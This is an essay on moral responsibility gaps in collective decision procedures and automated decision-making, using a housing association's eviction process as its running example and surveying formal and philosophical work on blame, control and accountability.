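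| Manager | Panel | A: only the manager's view counts | B: both must object to stop it, acting at once | B: both must object to stop it, manager first | C: either can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| objects | objects | tenant stays | tenant stays | tenant stays | tenant stays |
| objects | silent | tenant stays | eviction: nobody | eviction: panel | tenant stays |
| silent | objects | eviction: manager | eviction: nobody | eviction: nobody | tenant stays |
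| silent | silent | eviction: manager | eviction: nobody | eviction: nobody | eviction: both |

The association's present procedure is design A, because the panel can comment but cannot overrule. The manager is responsible for every eviction, whatever the panel does.

If the manager and the panel in design B submit their views at the same moment, neither can ensure that the tenant stays, because the other may keep silent. All three combinations that end in eviction are therefore gaps, including the one in which neither objects. If the manager goes first and the panel knows what she did, one gap closes. Once she has objected, the panel can save the tenant by objecting too, so it is responsible if it keeps silent. The two combinations in which she keeps silent remain gaps, because the panel can then do nothing and she could not have saved the tenant alone.

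Real institutions use design B. In Montana, a prisoner could obtain clemency only if a state board and then the governor supported it. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) describes the case of Barry Beach, who was sentenced in 1984 to 100 years for a murder, on evidence that many people came to doubt. If the board refused his petition, he would stay in prison and nobody would be counterfactually responsible, since the board could not free him without the governor and the governor would never have a say. Montana later moved, in effect, from design B to design A. In January 2015 the state's House of Representatives approved a bill that let the governor decide regardless of the board's view, and in November he freed Beach.

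Having people decide in turn often helps, because those who decide later know more. At road junctions, for example, give-way rules settle which driver has to wait, so a particular driver is responsible after a collision (Jiang and Naumov, *Higher-Order Responsibility*, 2025). But taking turns does not close every gap, as design B shows, and it cannot prevent diffusion. In design C, if both keep silent, both are responsible, because either could have stopped the eviction. This is still true if they act in turn, since each has the same power to object. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), Jiang and Naumov count diffusion as a fault, because each party can leave it to the other to act beforehand and blame the other afterwards.

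### Somebody who can decide either way

Naumov and Tao proved a theorem about procedures that have two possible outcomes and let everybody know what has happened so far. Such a procedure has no gaps if and only if every path through it contains a point at which one party can secure either outcome. They call that party a dictator at that point, and the whole procedure an elected dictatorship, because earlier choices may settle who the dictator will be.

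One half of the proof is short. If the manager could at some point have secured either outcome, she is responsible for whichever one occurs, because she could have secured the other.

For the other half, the claim is that in a procedure without gaps, the first party on any path who can secure one outcome can also secure the other. Suppose instead that the manager is the first party able to secure anything, and that she can make sure the tenant stays but not that he goes. Nobody else can make sure at that point that he goes, because she could stop them. If she uses her power to keep him, the others may act in ways that never give her the power to evict him, and they never acquire that power themselves because she can protect him at every later step. The tenant then stays, although at no point could anyone have made sure that he went. Nobody is responsible for his staying, so the procedure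 has a gap, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works with the outcomes exchanged.

This gives "decision owner" a fairly exact meaning. At some point in every case, the owner must be able to bring about either result without anyone's agreement; a name on the file is not enough. Different cases can have different owners, and an owner can hand a decision on and still be responsible for it. Naumov and Tao describe a dean who can say yes, say no, or refer a question to a committee of three that decides by majority vote on paper ballots. No member of the committee is ever individually responsible, since she cannot secure a result that the other two oppose. The dean is responsible whatever the committee decides, because the dean could have settled the question at the start.

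Someone is still responsible for an eviction when the tenant has a right of appeal, which Daniels and Sabin thought essential. If the head of housing hears the tenant's appeal and upholds the decision, she is responsible, because she could have reversed it. The manager is responsible too, because she could have chosen a repayment plan instead.

The theorem holds only for two outcomes. If the manager strikes one of the association's three options off the list and the panel picks one of the remaining two, there is no gap, because the panel could always have picked the other. Yet nobody can ever secure whichever of the three they like. The theorem also requires somebody to be responsible for each outcome, good or bad. If the association cares only about who is responsible for evictions, design C has no gap, although neither party can decide alone.

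Avoiding diffusion of responsibility also requires a dictator. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), Naumov and Tao consider procedures in which people act in turn and know what the others have done. If there are two parties, the only way to ensure that they are never both responsible is to let one secure any outcome from the start. If there are more, the procedure must be an elected dictatorship. But having a dictator does not always prevent diffusion. In their model of American law-making, Congress can pass or kill any bill, since it can override a veto. Yet when the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override him, both are responsible for its failure.

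### Responsible for the gap

Someone may be responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for an outcome. In design B with the manager going first, both gaps occur after she stays silent. Had she objected, either the tenant would have stayed or the panel would have been responsible for the eviction. She could therefore have prevented the gap, and Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility for the eviction.

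If the head of housing also has to object, and acts last, the manager's silence leaves nobody responsible at the first or second order, but the manager is then third-order responsible. Jiang and Naumov prove that when n parties each act once, in a known sequence, and some combination of choices would have avoided the harm, somebody is responsible at order n or lower. If the manager and the panel in design B act at the same moment, however, neither can rule out the gap, and nobody is responsible at any order.

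Jiang and Naumov give the example of a conference paper that nobody reviewed. If the chair assigned a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible. If the chair assigned nobody, the chair is responsible for the gap. This fits the head of housing, who designed a procedure in which nobody rechecked an account before the notice went out. It is less convincing for the silent manager in design B. Her silence settled the outcome for the tenant, who could reasonably think her responsible for his eviction, not merely for leaving nobody to blame.

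### Responsibility by degrees

Another way to deal with gaps is to let responsibility come in degrees. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, count the smallest number of other things, k, that would have had to be different for one party's conduct to be decisive. The party's degree of responsibility is then 1/(k+1), or zero if its conduct was not a cause of the outcome. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have had to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six who voted for the candidate has a degree of 1.

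In design B, if neither party objects, the manager's silence would have mattered only if the panel had acted differently. So k is 1 and her degree of responsibility is 1/2, as is the panel's. If only one objects, the silent party has a degree of 1 and the other has 0. In design C, if neither objects, each has a degree of 1, because either could have stopped the eviction by objecting alone. The degrees therefore do not always add up to 1, and an association that used them to divide a compensation bill would sometimes collect the full amount twice.

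The result also depends on how one describes the case. In an example Chockler and Halpern discuss, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If the description says only that the bottle breaks when either of them throws, both throws are causes. If it also records whose rock hit, Billy's throw is not a cause. Similarly, if the notice went out as soon as the manager kept silent, and the panel met a week later, the panel's silence seems not to be a cause, and its degree of responsibility should be zero, not one half.

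Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, found a further weakness. Suppose an eviction stops only if the head of housing and at least one of the manager and the panel object. If all three keep silent, translating the degree into their terms gives everyone 1/2, since each belongs to a pair that could have stopped the eviction and nobody could have stopped it alone. But the head belongs to every such pair. The alternative is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide the gains of cooperation. If the three join a group one by one, each person's value is the share of all possible orders in which their arrival gives the group the power to stop the eviction. The head gets 2/3 and the other two get 1/6 each, which seems a better description of who had the power.

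### Power is not the same as fault

Frankfurt stated the principle about doing otherwise in order to reject it, and his kind of counterexample applies to the housing office. Suppose the head of housing has resolved to order court action herself if the manager chooses a repayment plan. The manager, who doesn't know this, chooses court action because she thinks debtors deserve it, so the head never steps in. The manager could not have kept the tenant in his home, so she is not counterfactually responsible for the eviction. She still seems responsible for it, and the choice is certainly attributable to her in Watson's sense.

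The definition can also pick out someone who has done nothing wrong. Naumov's uncle once braked for a yellow light, and a lorry ran into him from behind. In Jiang and Naumov's description, the lorry was too heavy to stop in time, whatever its driver did. The uncle could have avoided the collision by driving on, so he is counterfactually responsible for it and the lorry driver is not. The lorry driver had presumably been following too closely, but the description begins after that choice. An investigator who examined the housing case only from the day the file reached the manager would likewise leave out the systems manager.

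Design C has the odder consequence that a manager who blocks an eviction is not responsible for blocking it. She would be responsible only if she could have made sure that the tenant left, and the panel could always have objected. This matters if keeping him was a mistake, for example because he had been threatening the family next door. The theorem implies that design C has a gap somewhere, since nobody can secure both outcomes, and that gap occurs when the manager blocks an eviction. Design B is design C with the outcomes exchanged, so its gaps occur when the tenant is evicted.

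The rival notion of *seeing to* an outcome fits the blocking manager better. Roughly, a party sees to an outcome by acting in a way that guarantees it, when it was not already inevitable. The manager who blocks the eviction sees to it that the tenant stays, and the manager who keeps silent in design B sees to it that the tenant is evicted.

When people act in turn, it is harder to say who saw to what. One proposal picks out whoever removed the last chance of a different outcome. Shi objects with the case of a doctor who leaves a critically ill patient untreated for six days and cures him on the seventh. The treatment removes the last chance that the patient will die, but the doctor deserves no credit for seeing to his recovery, because he might have died on any of the first six days. Shi therefore adds that the party must have been able to guarantee the outcome from the start and must have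 kept that ability throughout. This is how the different accounts treat each eviction when the manager acts before the panel:

| Eviction | Counterfactually responsible | Second-order responsible | Degree: manager, panel | Saw to it (Shi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: manager silent, panel objects | nobody | manager | 1, 0 | manager |
| B: both silent | nobody | manager | 1/2, 1/2 | manager |
| B: manager objects, panel silent | panel | nobody (no gap) | 0, 1 | panel |
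| C: both silent | both | nobody (no gap) | 1, 1 | nobody |

Shi proves that neither counterfactual responsibility nor seeing to it can replace the other, and that together they leave no gap when two parties act in turn. With three parties, there can be gaps. Suppose that Montana's legislature had rejected the bill and the board had then refused Beach's petition. The board would not have been counterfactually responsible for his imprisonment, because it could not have freed him. On Shi's definition it would not have seen to his imprisonment either, because the legislature could earlier have taken away the board's veto. This seems too lenient to the board, whose refusal would have kept him in prison. Shi answers that the legislature and the board would both have been responsible for the gap.

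### Votes and committees

Secret ballots are difficult for both notions of responsibility. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, imagine three people who all vote to kill a cat. Nobody could have saved the cat alone, and no single vote guaranteed its death, yet all three seem responsible.

*Voids or Fragmentation* (Braham and van Hees, 2018) sets a lower bar, which all three voters meet. A person is responsible if she can act autonomously, her conduct was a cause of the outcome, and she had an alternative that made her less likely to contribute to it. Porter and colleagues borrow Braham and van Hees's test for causes. On this account, anyone who keeps silent in design B is responsible for the eviction. Some cases still leave nobody responsible. If two friends agree to meet but forget to settle where, and go to different cafés, neither could have done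 anything that made a meeting more likely.

Braham and van Hees also prove that a procedure without a dictator can avoid such gaps only by allowing what they call fragmentation, in which people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. Their example is a hiring committee, but the same can happen when three housing officers vote on a tenant's file. One votes for a repayment plan, one for a transfer and the chair for court action, and the chair's casting vote breaks the tie. The officer who voted for a transfer contributed to the tie and could have voted for the repayment plan, so she is responsible for the tenant's having to leave his home. She is not responsible for the court case, since a transfer would have avoided it. Only the chair is responsible for everything that happened. This division seems fair to the officers, but a tenant who wants one person to answer for his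 eviction may get only partial answers from several people.

A harder case is the committee of Ann, Bob and Cara, which voted separately on the debt and the repayment plan and so evicted a tenant whom Bob and Cara wanted to keep. None of them is counterfactually responsible, because any two could have outvoted the third on both questions. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, each has a degree of responsibility of 1, because a different vote from any of them would have saved the tenant. Bob could have saved him by voting that the debt was not real, but he believed it was, and it seems harsh to blame him for answering the committee's question honestly. In cases where every member opposes the final result, Pettit concludes that no member is responsible for it, which is one reason to hold the group itself responsible.

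### Power without knowledge

The housing manager had the power to keep the tenant in his home, but she did not know that he had paid. Naumov and Tao illustrate this problem with drawing straws. Alice holds a long and a short straw with the ends hidden, and Bob picks one. However she holds them, one of his two choices would win, so he has a strategy for winning in the sense defined above. Nobody would blame him for picking the wrong straw, because he could not tell which was which.

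A manager in design A can be in Bob's position. Suppose two files on her desk look identical. One tenant has paid, and court action would wrongly take his home. The other cannot afford any repayment plan, and a plan would only let his debt grow until he lost his home anyway and owed twice as much. For each file, one of her choices would avoid the worse outcome, but she cannot tell which. Following earlier writers, Naumov and Tao hold a party responsible only if it knew which strategy would have prevented the outcome. By this stricter test, neither she nor anyone else is responsible, so there is a gap even though she can decide either way.

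The theorem therefore changes when people lack information. There is still no gap if every path contains a point at which somebody *knows how* to secure either outcome, but some gap-free procedures don't meet this condition. Every gap-free procedure does have, on every path, someone who knows how to secure one outcome and has some way, known to her or not, of securing the other. A procedure can meet this weaker condition and still have gaps. A decision owner therefore needs to know how to use her power.

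This does not excuse a manager who could have found out. If she can ring both tenants before choosing, she knows a strategy, which is to ring and act on the answer, so she is responsible. An association can close this kind of gap by giving its managers the time and means to check a file.

Chockler and Halpern account for ignorance with a separate measure, the degree of blame. This is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected her action to have, averaged over the situations she thought possible. In one example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows who. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the housing manager believes that one file in fifty is wrong, her degree of blame for evicting a tenant who has paid is 1/50, although her degree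 of responsibility is 1.

One can also calculate blame from what a person ought to have known. If a doctor has never heard of a drug's side effects and they kill a patient, he has no blame relative to what he believed, but his blame may be high relative to what the medical literature would have taught him. If the systems manager had passed on the warning about missing payments, the housing manager's figure of one in fifty would have been much too low. Chockler and Halpern do not offer these calculations as moral verdicts, because their definitions ignore intentions and the merits of the alternatives. They hold that President Truman was partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that this does not settle whether he acted wrongly.

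### Can an organisation check its own procedure?

Two parties who can each object or keep silent produce four combinations of choices, which are easy to check by hand, but twenty produce 1,048,576. Organisations write rules instead of listing every combination, and Jiang and Naumov ask how hard it is to tell from the rules whether a procedure has gaps. A procedure has no gaps if, *for every* combination of choices that ends in harm, *there is* a party and an action such that, *for every* later choice by the others, the harm would not have happened. This alternation of "for every" and "there is" makes the problem hard. Checking for gaps is complete for the complexity class Π₃, which means that it is as hard as any problem with this three-part form. Checking for diffusion is complete for the easier class Π₂, and so is checking for both faults at once. If one also accepts higher-order responsibility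 up to order d, the check for gaps rises to Π₂ₔ₊₁.

No program can quickly check every rule book that an organisation might write, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. These results concern the worst case, and a procedure with three or four sign-offs is easy to check. For a long chain of approvals, it is probably wiser to include a point in every case at which one informed person can decide either way, so that the procedure needs no check.

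Mohsen and Naumov, by contrast, regard several responsible parties as a safeguard, because if one overseer fails, another can still prevent the harm. They ask when an organisation can reassign the steps of a procedure so that at least k parties are responsible for every harmful outcome. They prove that whenever this is possible, k parties are enough, and that a program can find the assignment efficiently from a complete diagram of the procedure. The largest possible k is the smallest number of separate mistakes that lead to the harm. In design C an eviction takes two silences, so two people can be responsible for it. In design B a single silence is enough, so no assignment can make two people responsible for every eviction. To make even one person responsible for every eviction, the association would have to give both objections to the same person, which is design A.

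## Do automated steps create a responsibility gap?

The responsibility gaps in Naumov and Tao's theorem come from the rules for combining people's choices, so they could also occur in an office that did everything on paper. Philosophers of technology worry about gaps caused by software, especially software that learns.

Neither of the housing association's programs learns from data. An engineer could find the fault that sent a tenant's payments to his neighbour's account, and the head of housing set the eight-week threshold herself. Suppose the association buys a program that has learned from the records of past tenancies. It uses a tenant's payment history to estimate how likely he is to keep to a repayment plan, then marks one of the three options in his file as recommended, though the housing manager still chooses. One file belongs to a cleaner who fell behind when his hours were irregular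 and has since found steady work. The program recommends court action, the manager chooses it, and the cleaner loses a home he could have kept. Every figure in the file was right, and nobody had ignored a warning.

### The argument from lost control

The debate goes back to *The responsibility gap* (2004) by Andreas Matthias, who worked as a programmer before he took up the ethics of robots. He begins with ordinary machines. A manual tells the operator what the machine will do, and by using it as the manual describes she accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns his house down with one has himself to blame, unless the candle exploded. In each case responsibility goes to whoever had control. Matthias thinks that learning machines break this arrangement, and the argument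 that he and later writers built on this runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and having a choice of actions.
2. The people who make and operate a learning machine cannot predict what it will do in a particular case, so none of them has enough control over it.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
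4. Some of the harm that such machines do is harm for which somebody ought to be responsible.
5. So there is harm for which somebody ought to be responsible and nobody is.

Matthias focuses mostly on the loss of control. A programmer who writes every instruction can find any error and is responsible for it. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large matrix of numerical weights, which nobody can read as a list of facts and rules, so people can only test it on examples. Reinforcement learning reduces control further, because the system improves partly by making mistakes and may keep learning while it is in use. Matthias imagines a group of lifts that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average,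 but it could not have foreseen this delay. Matthias does not think statistics help, because even if 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance, this one could still make an error.

Matthias says much less about why anybody ought to be responsible. He describes a vehicle on Mars that a technician steers from Earth, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. It falls into a hole in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost, as it does with other accidents. Matthias sees nothing wrong with this. It is unclear why it would be worse if the vehicle had steered itself into the hole using what it had learned about the terrain. His own main worry seems to be that people will go on unjustly blaming makers and operators for things they could not control. Several replies to him start from his weak case for why anybody ought to be responsible.

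Matthias also considers the housing association's arrangement. One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. Its designers tuned it to avoid missing cancers, even though this causes false alarms. An expert could confirm each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. Matthias calls this the trivial solution and rejects it, because the program is for places that have no expert, and if every machine could have one, nobody would need the machine. This is too quick, since an organisation may want software to save its experts time or make their decisions more consistent. But he adds that supervision also fails, even with a person present, when the machine has more information than the supervisor or works too fast for her.

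He concluded that society had to live with the gap until it changed its moral practices and laws, because doing without learning machines was unrealistic. Nearly twenty years later, he emphasised power more. According to The Irish Times (2023), he thinks nobody will close the gap without taking on large technology companies such as Apple and Google, and wealthy people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

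### Weapons and the wish to punish

The claim that somebody ought to be responsible is most persuasive in Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), which considers weapons that choose their own targets. *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) retraces his argument. The programmers are not responsible, because the decisions of a weapon that learns may reflect its experience more than its original program. The commander is not responsible, because his orders no longer determine which targets it attacks. The weapon itself could be responsible only if it had inner states as complex as ours and could express them in ways that made the same moral demands on us as other people do. It does not meet that condition, so nobody is responsible for what it does. A soldier who committed the same act would immediately face a war crimes charge. Sparrow thought a war can be fought justly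 only if someone can be responsible for the killing, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

The philosopher John Danaher proposed a narrower gap in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). Drawing on psychological research, he argued that people have an innate desire to see wrongdoers punished. When a robot does the harm, that desire has no proper target, and one danger is that people will pick a scapegoat. Steven Kraaijeveld replied that these feelings are a poor guide to who deserves blame, so they cannot justify retribution. Danaher's worry remains, because an angry public may punish the wrong person whether or not its anger is justified. In the cleaner's case, the obvious target is the housing manager, whose name is on the file.

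### Four kinds of gap

Matthias, Sparrow and Danaher were concerned with blame or punishment. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that responsibility gaps can involve more than blame.

The gap Matthias described is a *culpability gap*, in which everyone involved in a wrong has a legitimate excuse. After a crash with a partly automated car, the driver, the manufacturer, the software suppliers and the agency that licensed the driver may each be able to say they could not reasonably have foreseen it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that companies and bureaucracies produced such gaps long before machines could learn.

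A *moral accountability gap* occurs when people lose the ability to explain their conduct to one another. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic program may be unable to tell her patient what led to the diagnosis. The program's designers may not know either, and firms that guard their trade secrets make it harder to find out.

A *public accountability gap* opens when a public body cannot explain its decisions to a forum in Bovens's sense. Officials who met citizens in person once had considerable discretion in such decisions. Much of that discretion has passed to the programmers who translate the law into software and the analysts who manage the data. Both groups often work for private contractors. The writer Virginia Eubanks has described contractors for American states who could not or would not explain the mistakes of their welfare systems.

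An *active responsibility gap* can arise when the people who make or use a system do not realise that they have a duty to prevent harm, or know their duty but cannot act on it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that the effects of its products on privacy are not her concern. Soldiers may know their duty but be unable to act on it if they have too little training with a new weapon and their superiors press them to use it.

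Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, objects to putting these four gaps under one name. He defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility people strongly feel somebody should bear and how much anyone can be assigned under the leading theories. An explanation might close the public accountability gap without changing that mismatch. He is right that the four have different causes and remedies, but an organisation that wants to know what it will lose by adopting new software has reason to look at all of them.

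### Who had control after all?

Johannes Himmelreich argues that someone does have control. In his example, a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon cannot control whom it kills, but he does control the risk that it will kill wrongly, and that is enough to make him responsible. The same reasoning applies to the housing office. The manager cannot tell why the program's forecast favoured court action for the cleaner, but she knows that forecasts are sometimes wrong, and she decided to act on this one without telephoning him. The head of housing took a similar risk with every tenant when she bought the program. Both could control the risk to the cleaner without predicting the outcome of his case.

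In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard disputes the claim that somebody ought to be responsible. He argues that if we can trace the harm to a person, she is responsible. If we can't, and the machine is not a fitting object of blame, then it was a mistake to demand a culprit and there is no gap. Tigard also thinks people can hold one another responsible in ways other than blame. If the cleaner finds nobody to blame, he can still demand reasons, and the manager has to give them.

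Köhler, Roughley and Sauer (2018) are also sceptical. On their definition, a gap exists when it seems fitting to hold someone to account for an outcome to some degree, but either there is no suitable person or the suitable people are all responsible to a lesser degree. This allows for partial gaps, and the cleaner's case may be one, since the manager seems to deserve mild criticism for not telephoning and the cleaner has lost his home. Da Silva thinks the standard examples are like this. But small faults have always caused great harm. Most drivers glance at the radio every day, and if one of them hits a child while doing so, the feeling that he deserves less blame than the harm calls for has nothing to do with software.

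Peter Königs accepts that software may sometimes leave nobody responsible, but denies that this is a distinct problem. In his view, if somebody was careless or malicious, that person is to blame, however independent the machine. Otherwise the harm was an accident. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller had made a similar point about bridges, which sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions. They think people can accept this if the risk to each of them is as low as engineers can make it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable precautions are for a bridge, but lawyers dispute what they are for learning systems. That seems a good reason to draw up standards soon, but it hardly shows that nobody could meet them.

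Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, argues that Königs contradicts himself by accepting that responsibility gaps exist while denying that they are a problem, since a gap, like a calamity, is bad by definition. This argument is weak, because Königs could speak of blameless accidents instead. Champagne's better argument is that nobody can "foresee and limit" what a truly autonomous machine will do, just as parents cannot for their adult children, so the usual talk of carelessness does not apply. But he means autonomy in a strict sense, close to free will, and says that only this kind produces gaps. The association's program can only mark one of three options, and the people who installed it decided what would happen next.

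### Control in the wrong place

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further than the other sceptics and argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting but nobody can be blamed. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. So whenever blame is fitting, somebody can be blamed, and the definition contradicts itself.

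This refutes one definition of a gap but not others. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer require only that blame *seem* fitting, and it can seem fitting when it is not. The cleaner may be convinced that somebody deserves blame even if an inquiry rightly concludes that nobody does. He would still have a grievance that nobody's account of responsibility can satisfy, which is roughly what Da Silva means by a mismatch.

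Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more convincing when they explain why people believe in gaps. People move too quickly from "something terrible happened" to "somebody is to blame", and they forget that blame can be indirect, as it is for a drunk driver who should never have got into his car. Someone else can also be indirectly to blame, such as a person who sabotaged the car. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish operators, who contribute directly to what an organisation or a machine does, from enablers such as designers, safety officers and regulators, who make its operation possible. If a factory machine injures a worker because the safety officers left out a safeguard, the operators have an excuse, and the safety officers are to blame. As for Sparrow's soldier, they think it is a mistake to judge a machine by what an adult would deserve. A better comparison might be a young child, since nobody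 blames young children or thinks their innocence creates a gap.

They prefer to talk about *control gaps*. An agent has a control gap if it has less control over what happens than it should have, or should imitate, in response to moral reasons. The sign of a control gap is that the agent exposes others to an unacceptable risk. A drunk driver has a control gap, but a sober driver who crashes because the sun dazzles her does not, however terrible the accident. The people who build, test and license an artificial agent have a duty to make sure that it has no control gap, and they are to blame for the harm if they neglect that duty.

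In the cleaner's case, the program had a large influence on whether he kept his home, but it was sensitive only to his payment history. The association relied on the manager to notice everything else. If she had four minutes for each file, the program and the manager together had a control gap, and the head of housing should have closed it. An auditor could have found it before anyone lost a home, because a control gap exists from the day the procedure starts, whereas nobody can discover a responsibility gap until some harm has occurred. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest several remedies, including meaningful human control, which requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that people be able to trace its behaviour to someone who understands it.

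Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes replacing the old concept with two new ones. An *epistemic responsibility gap* is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame, and a *control misalignment* is a wrong distribution of control. The association could easily have both. The cleaner cannot tell whether the fault lies with the supplier's choice of training records, the staff who set up the program or the manager, and finding out may take an inquiry. The manager has the final say but little idea how reliable the forecasts are, while the supplier knows how reliable they are but has no say. The cleaner's problem is much like Thompson's problem of many hands. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the gap attributed to artificial intelligence always reduces either to many hands or to the responsibility of collective agents,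 depending on what kind of agency one thinks the software has. Many hands seems the right description for a program that only recommends.

### Being responsible and being held responsible

Oimann and Tollon stay neutral on whether gaps exist. They attribute the two sides' lack of progress to an older disagreement that began with P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Before Strawson, most philosophers assumed that people must *be* responsible, because of capacities such as free will, before anyone can properly *hold* them responsible. Strawson reversed this order, arguing that to be responsible is to be a fitting target of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, which are part of ordinary relations between people.

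Oimann and Tollon sort seven writers by the language they use. Sparrow and Heather Roff, who also writes on weapons, look for capacities such as control, fail to find them, and conclude that there is a gap. Himmelreich, Kraaijeveld and Danaher also look for capacities, but Oimann and Tollon read them as sceptics about gaps. Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh start from people's practices and find no gap. Oimann and Tollon came across nobody who started from practices and found a gap. This is to be expected, because people can adapt their practices to a new machine, but whether a person had control is a matter of fact.

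The distinction is useful, but it may settle less than its proponents hope. Those who think responsibility depends on our practices of blame have to explain why a society that began to blame toddlers would be making a mistake. They usually answer that blame must be fitting. But then they must decide whether the cleaner's anger at the manager is fitting, and it is hard to see how they could do that without asking what the manager knew and could have done. The disagreement matters more for rules that people have yet to make. If responsibility depends on practices, the association and its tenants could agree that whoever signs a notice must be able to explain it, and this would change what the manager is responsible for from then on.

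Oimann and Tollon also complain that the debate has relied almost entirely on examples of weapons and driverless cars, and has discussed even these in general terms. How much control people have depends on the particular system and where they use it.

### What remains when a person chooses

The arguments of Matthias and Sparrow work best for machines that act alone. In the housing office a person stands between the program and the tenant, and the four gaps fare differently:

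| Kind of gap | Does it remain when software proposes and a person chooses? | In the cleaner's case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Rarely, if the person can check the proposal | The manager could have telephoned. If she had no time to, the blame moves to whoever set her workload |
| Moral accountability | In part | She can say why she followed the recommendation, but not why the program made it |
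| Public accountability | Yes, even if the software learns nothing | The supplier decided what the program should count as a successful repayment plan, and does not answer to the board or the ombudsman |
| Active responsibility | Yes, and it may grow | The manager assumes that the program has weighed the case, and the supplier assumes that she will |

Whether the manager can check a recommendation depends on what she would need to know. She cannot compare the cleaner with thousands of earlier tenants, so the program has the advantage in information that Matthias described. But she could have learned in a short conversation that he had found steady work, which the program could not detect. On files like his, she is well placed to catch the program's mistakes if somebody tells her what it leaves out.

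In other procedures the person may have nothing to add. Suppose that a program reads biopsy images more accurately than any doctor in the hospital, and a doctor must sign each result. She can reject a diagnosis, but she has no good way to tell which ones to reject. In the formal terms of the last section, she has the power to prevent the error without knowing how to use it. To blame her would be the injustice that Matthias feared. If the hospital tested the program properly and told patients how often it fails, a wrong diagnosis may simply be an accident. If it did not, the people who installed the program are to blame. (Whether a choice made on such terms still expresses the doctor's own judgement, or leaves a gap in attributability, is a separate question.)

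Philosophers have therefore focused mostly on the culpability gap, though it is the least likely of the four to occur in this kind of procedure. The public accountability gap is far more ordinary. It can come from a trade secrets clause in a contract, and the association could prevent it by refusing to sign.

### Sparing people a burden

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome, though nearly everyone else in this debate assumes that a gap would be bad.

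Danaher's argument concerns tragic choices, in which two obligations conflict and neither cancels the other. Suppose that the housing association has one ground-floor flat and two tenants who can no longer climb stairs. Whichever tenant gets it, the association fails the other. Danaher takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams the idea that moral conflicts are like conflicts between desires. A false belief disappears when I discover the truth, but if I want to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York and choose Aruba, I may still regret missing New York. Similarly, the claim of the tenant who did not get the flat remains after the manager has decided.

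Danaher describes three ways to cope with a tragic choice. People can persuade themselves that the choice was not tragic, which is comfortable but dishonest. They can take responsibility and live with the result, which develops their character but can expose them to guilt and to unfair blame for a choice with no right answer. Or they can delegate the choice, as two farmers do when they ask an arbitrator to divide a field. Delegating to other people moves the burden onto them. For example, the moderators who review violent and abusive posts for Facebook suffer so that its users don't have to see such posts. A machine, as far as anyone can tell, does not suffer. Delegating to one could therefore relieve people with little harm to others, but only if nobody traces responsibility for the choice back to the people who delegated it, which means accepting a responsibility gap.

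Danaher limits the claim in several ways. It covers only tragic choices, the machine must be reliable, and people who delegate too often may lose the ability to make moral decisions. He also answers some objections:

- **A lottery would do.** Shipwrecked sailors draw lots to decide who leaves an overloaded raft, and nobody needs a learning machine for that. Danaher agrees that lots are sometimes best, but thinks that a choice such as how to divide a hospital budget calls for weighing many considerations.
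- **Whoever delegates stays responsible.** The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that hospital managers who let a machine allocate their resources are as responsible for the result as if they had done it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even if the result is not, and that people should not have to bear responsibility for tragic outcomes in the first place.
- **Delegation can be a cover.** Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) call it agency laundering when someone obscures their own responsibility by having a technology act and letting it forestall demands for an account. One of their examples is Facebook, which blamed the complexity of its system when advertisers could target antisemites. Danaher answers that if a choice is truly tragic there is no responsibility worth hiding, and that an organisation should have to show openly that it is tragic before it delegates.
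- **Software makes the sacrifice more visible.** After journalists at ProPublica reported in 2016 that a program used in American courts wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, researchers showed that several reasonable standards of fairness cannot all hold at once. A programmer has to choose between them explicitly, where a judge could leave the matter vague. Danaher concedes this, but notes that designers can also build systems that do not reveal how they weigh things.

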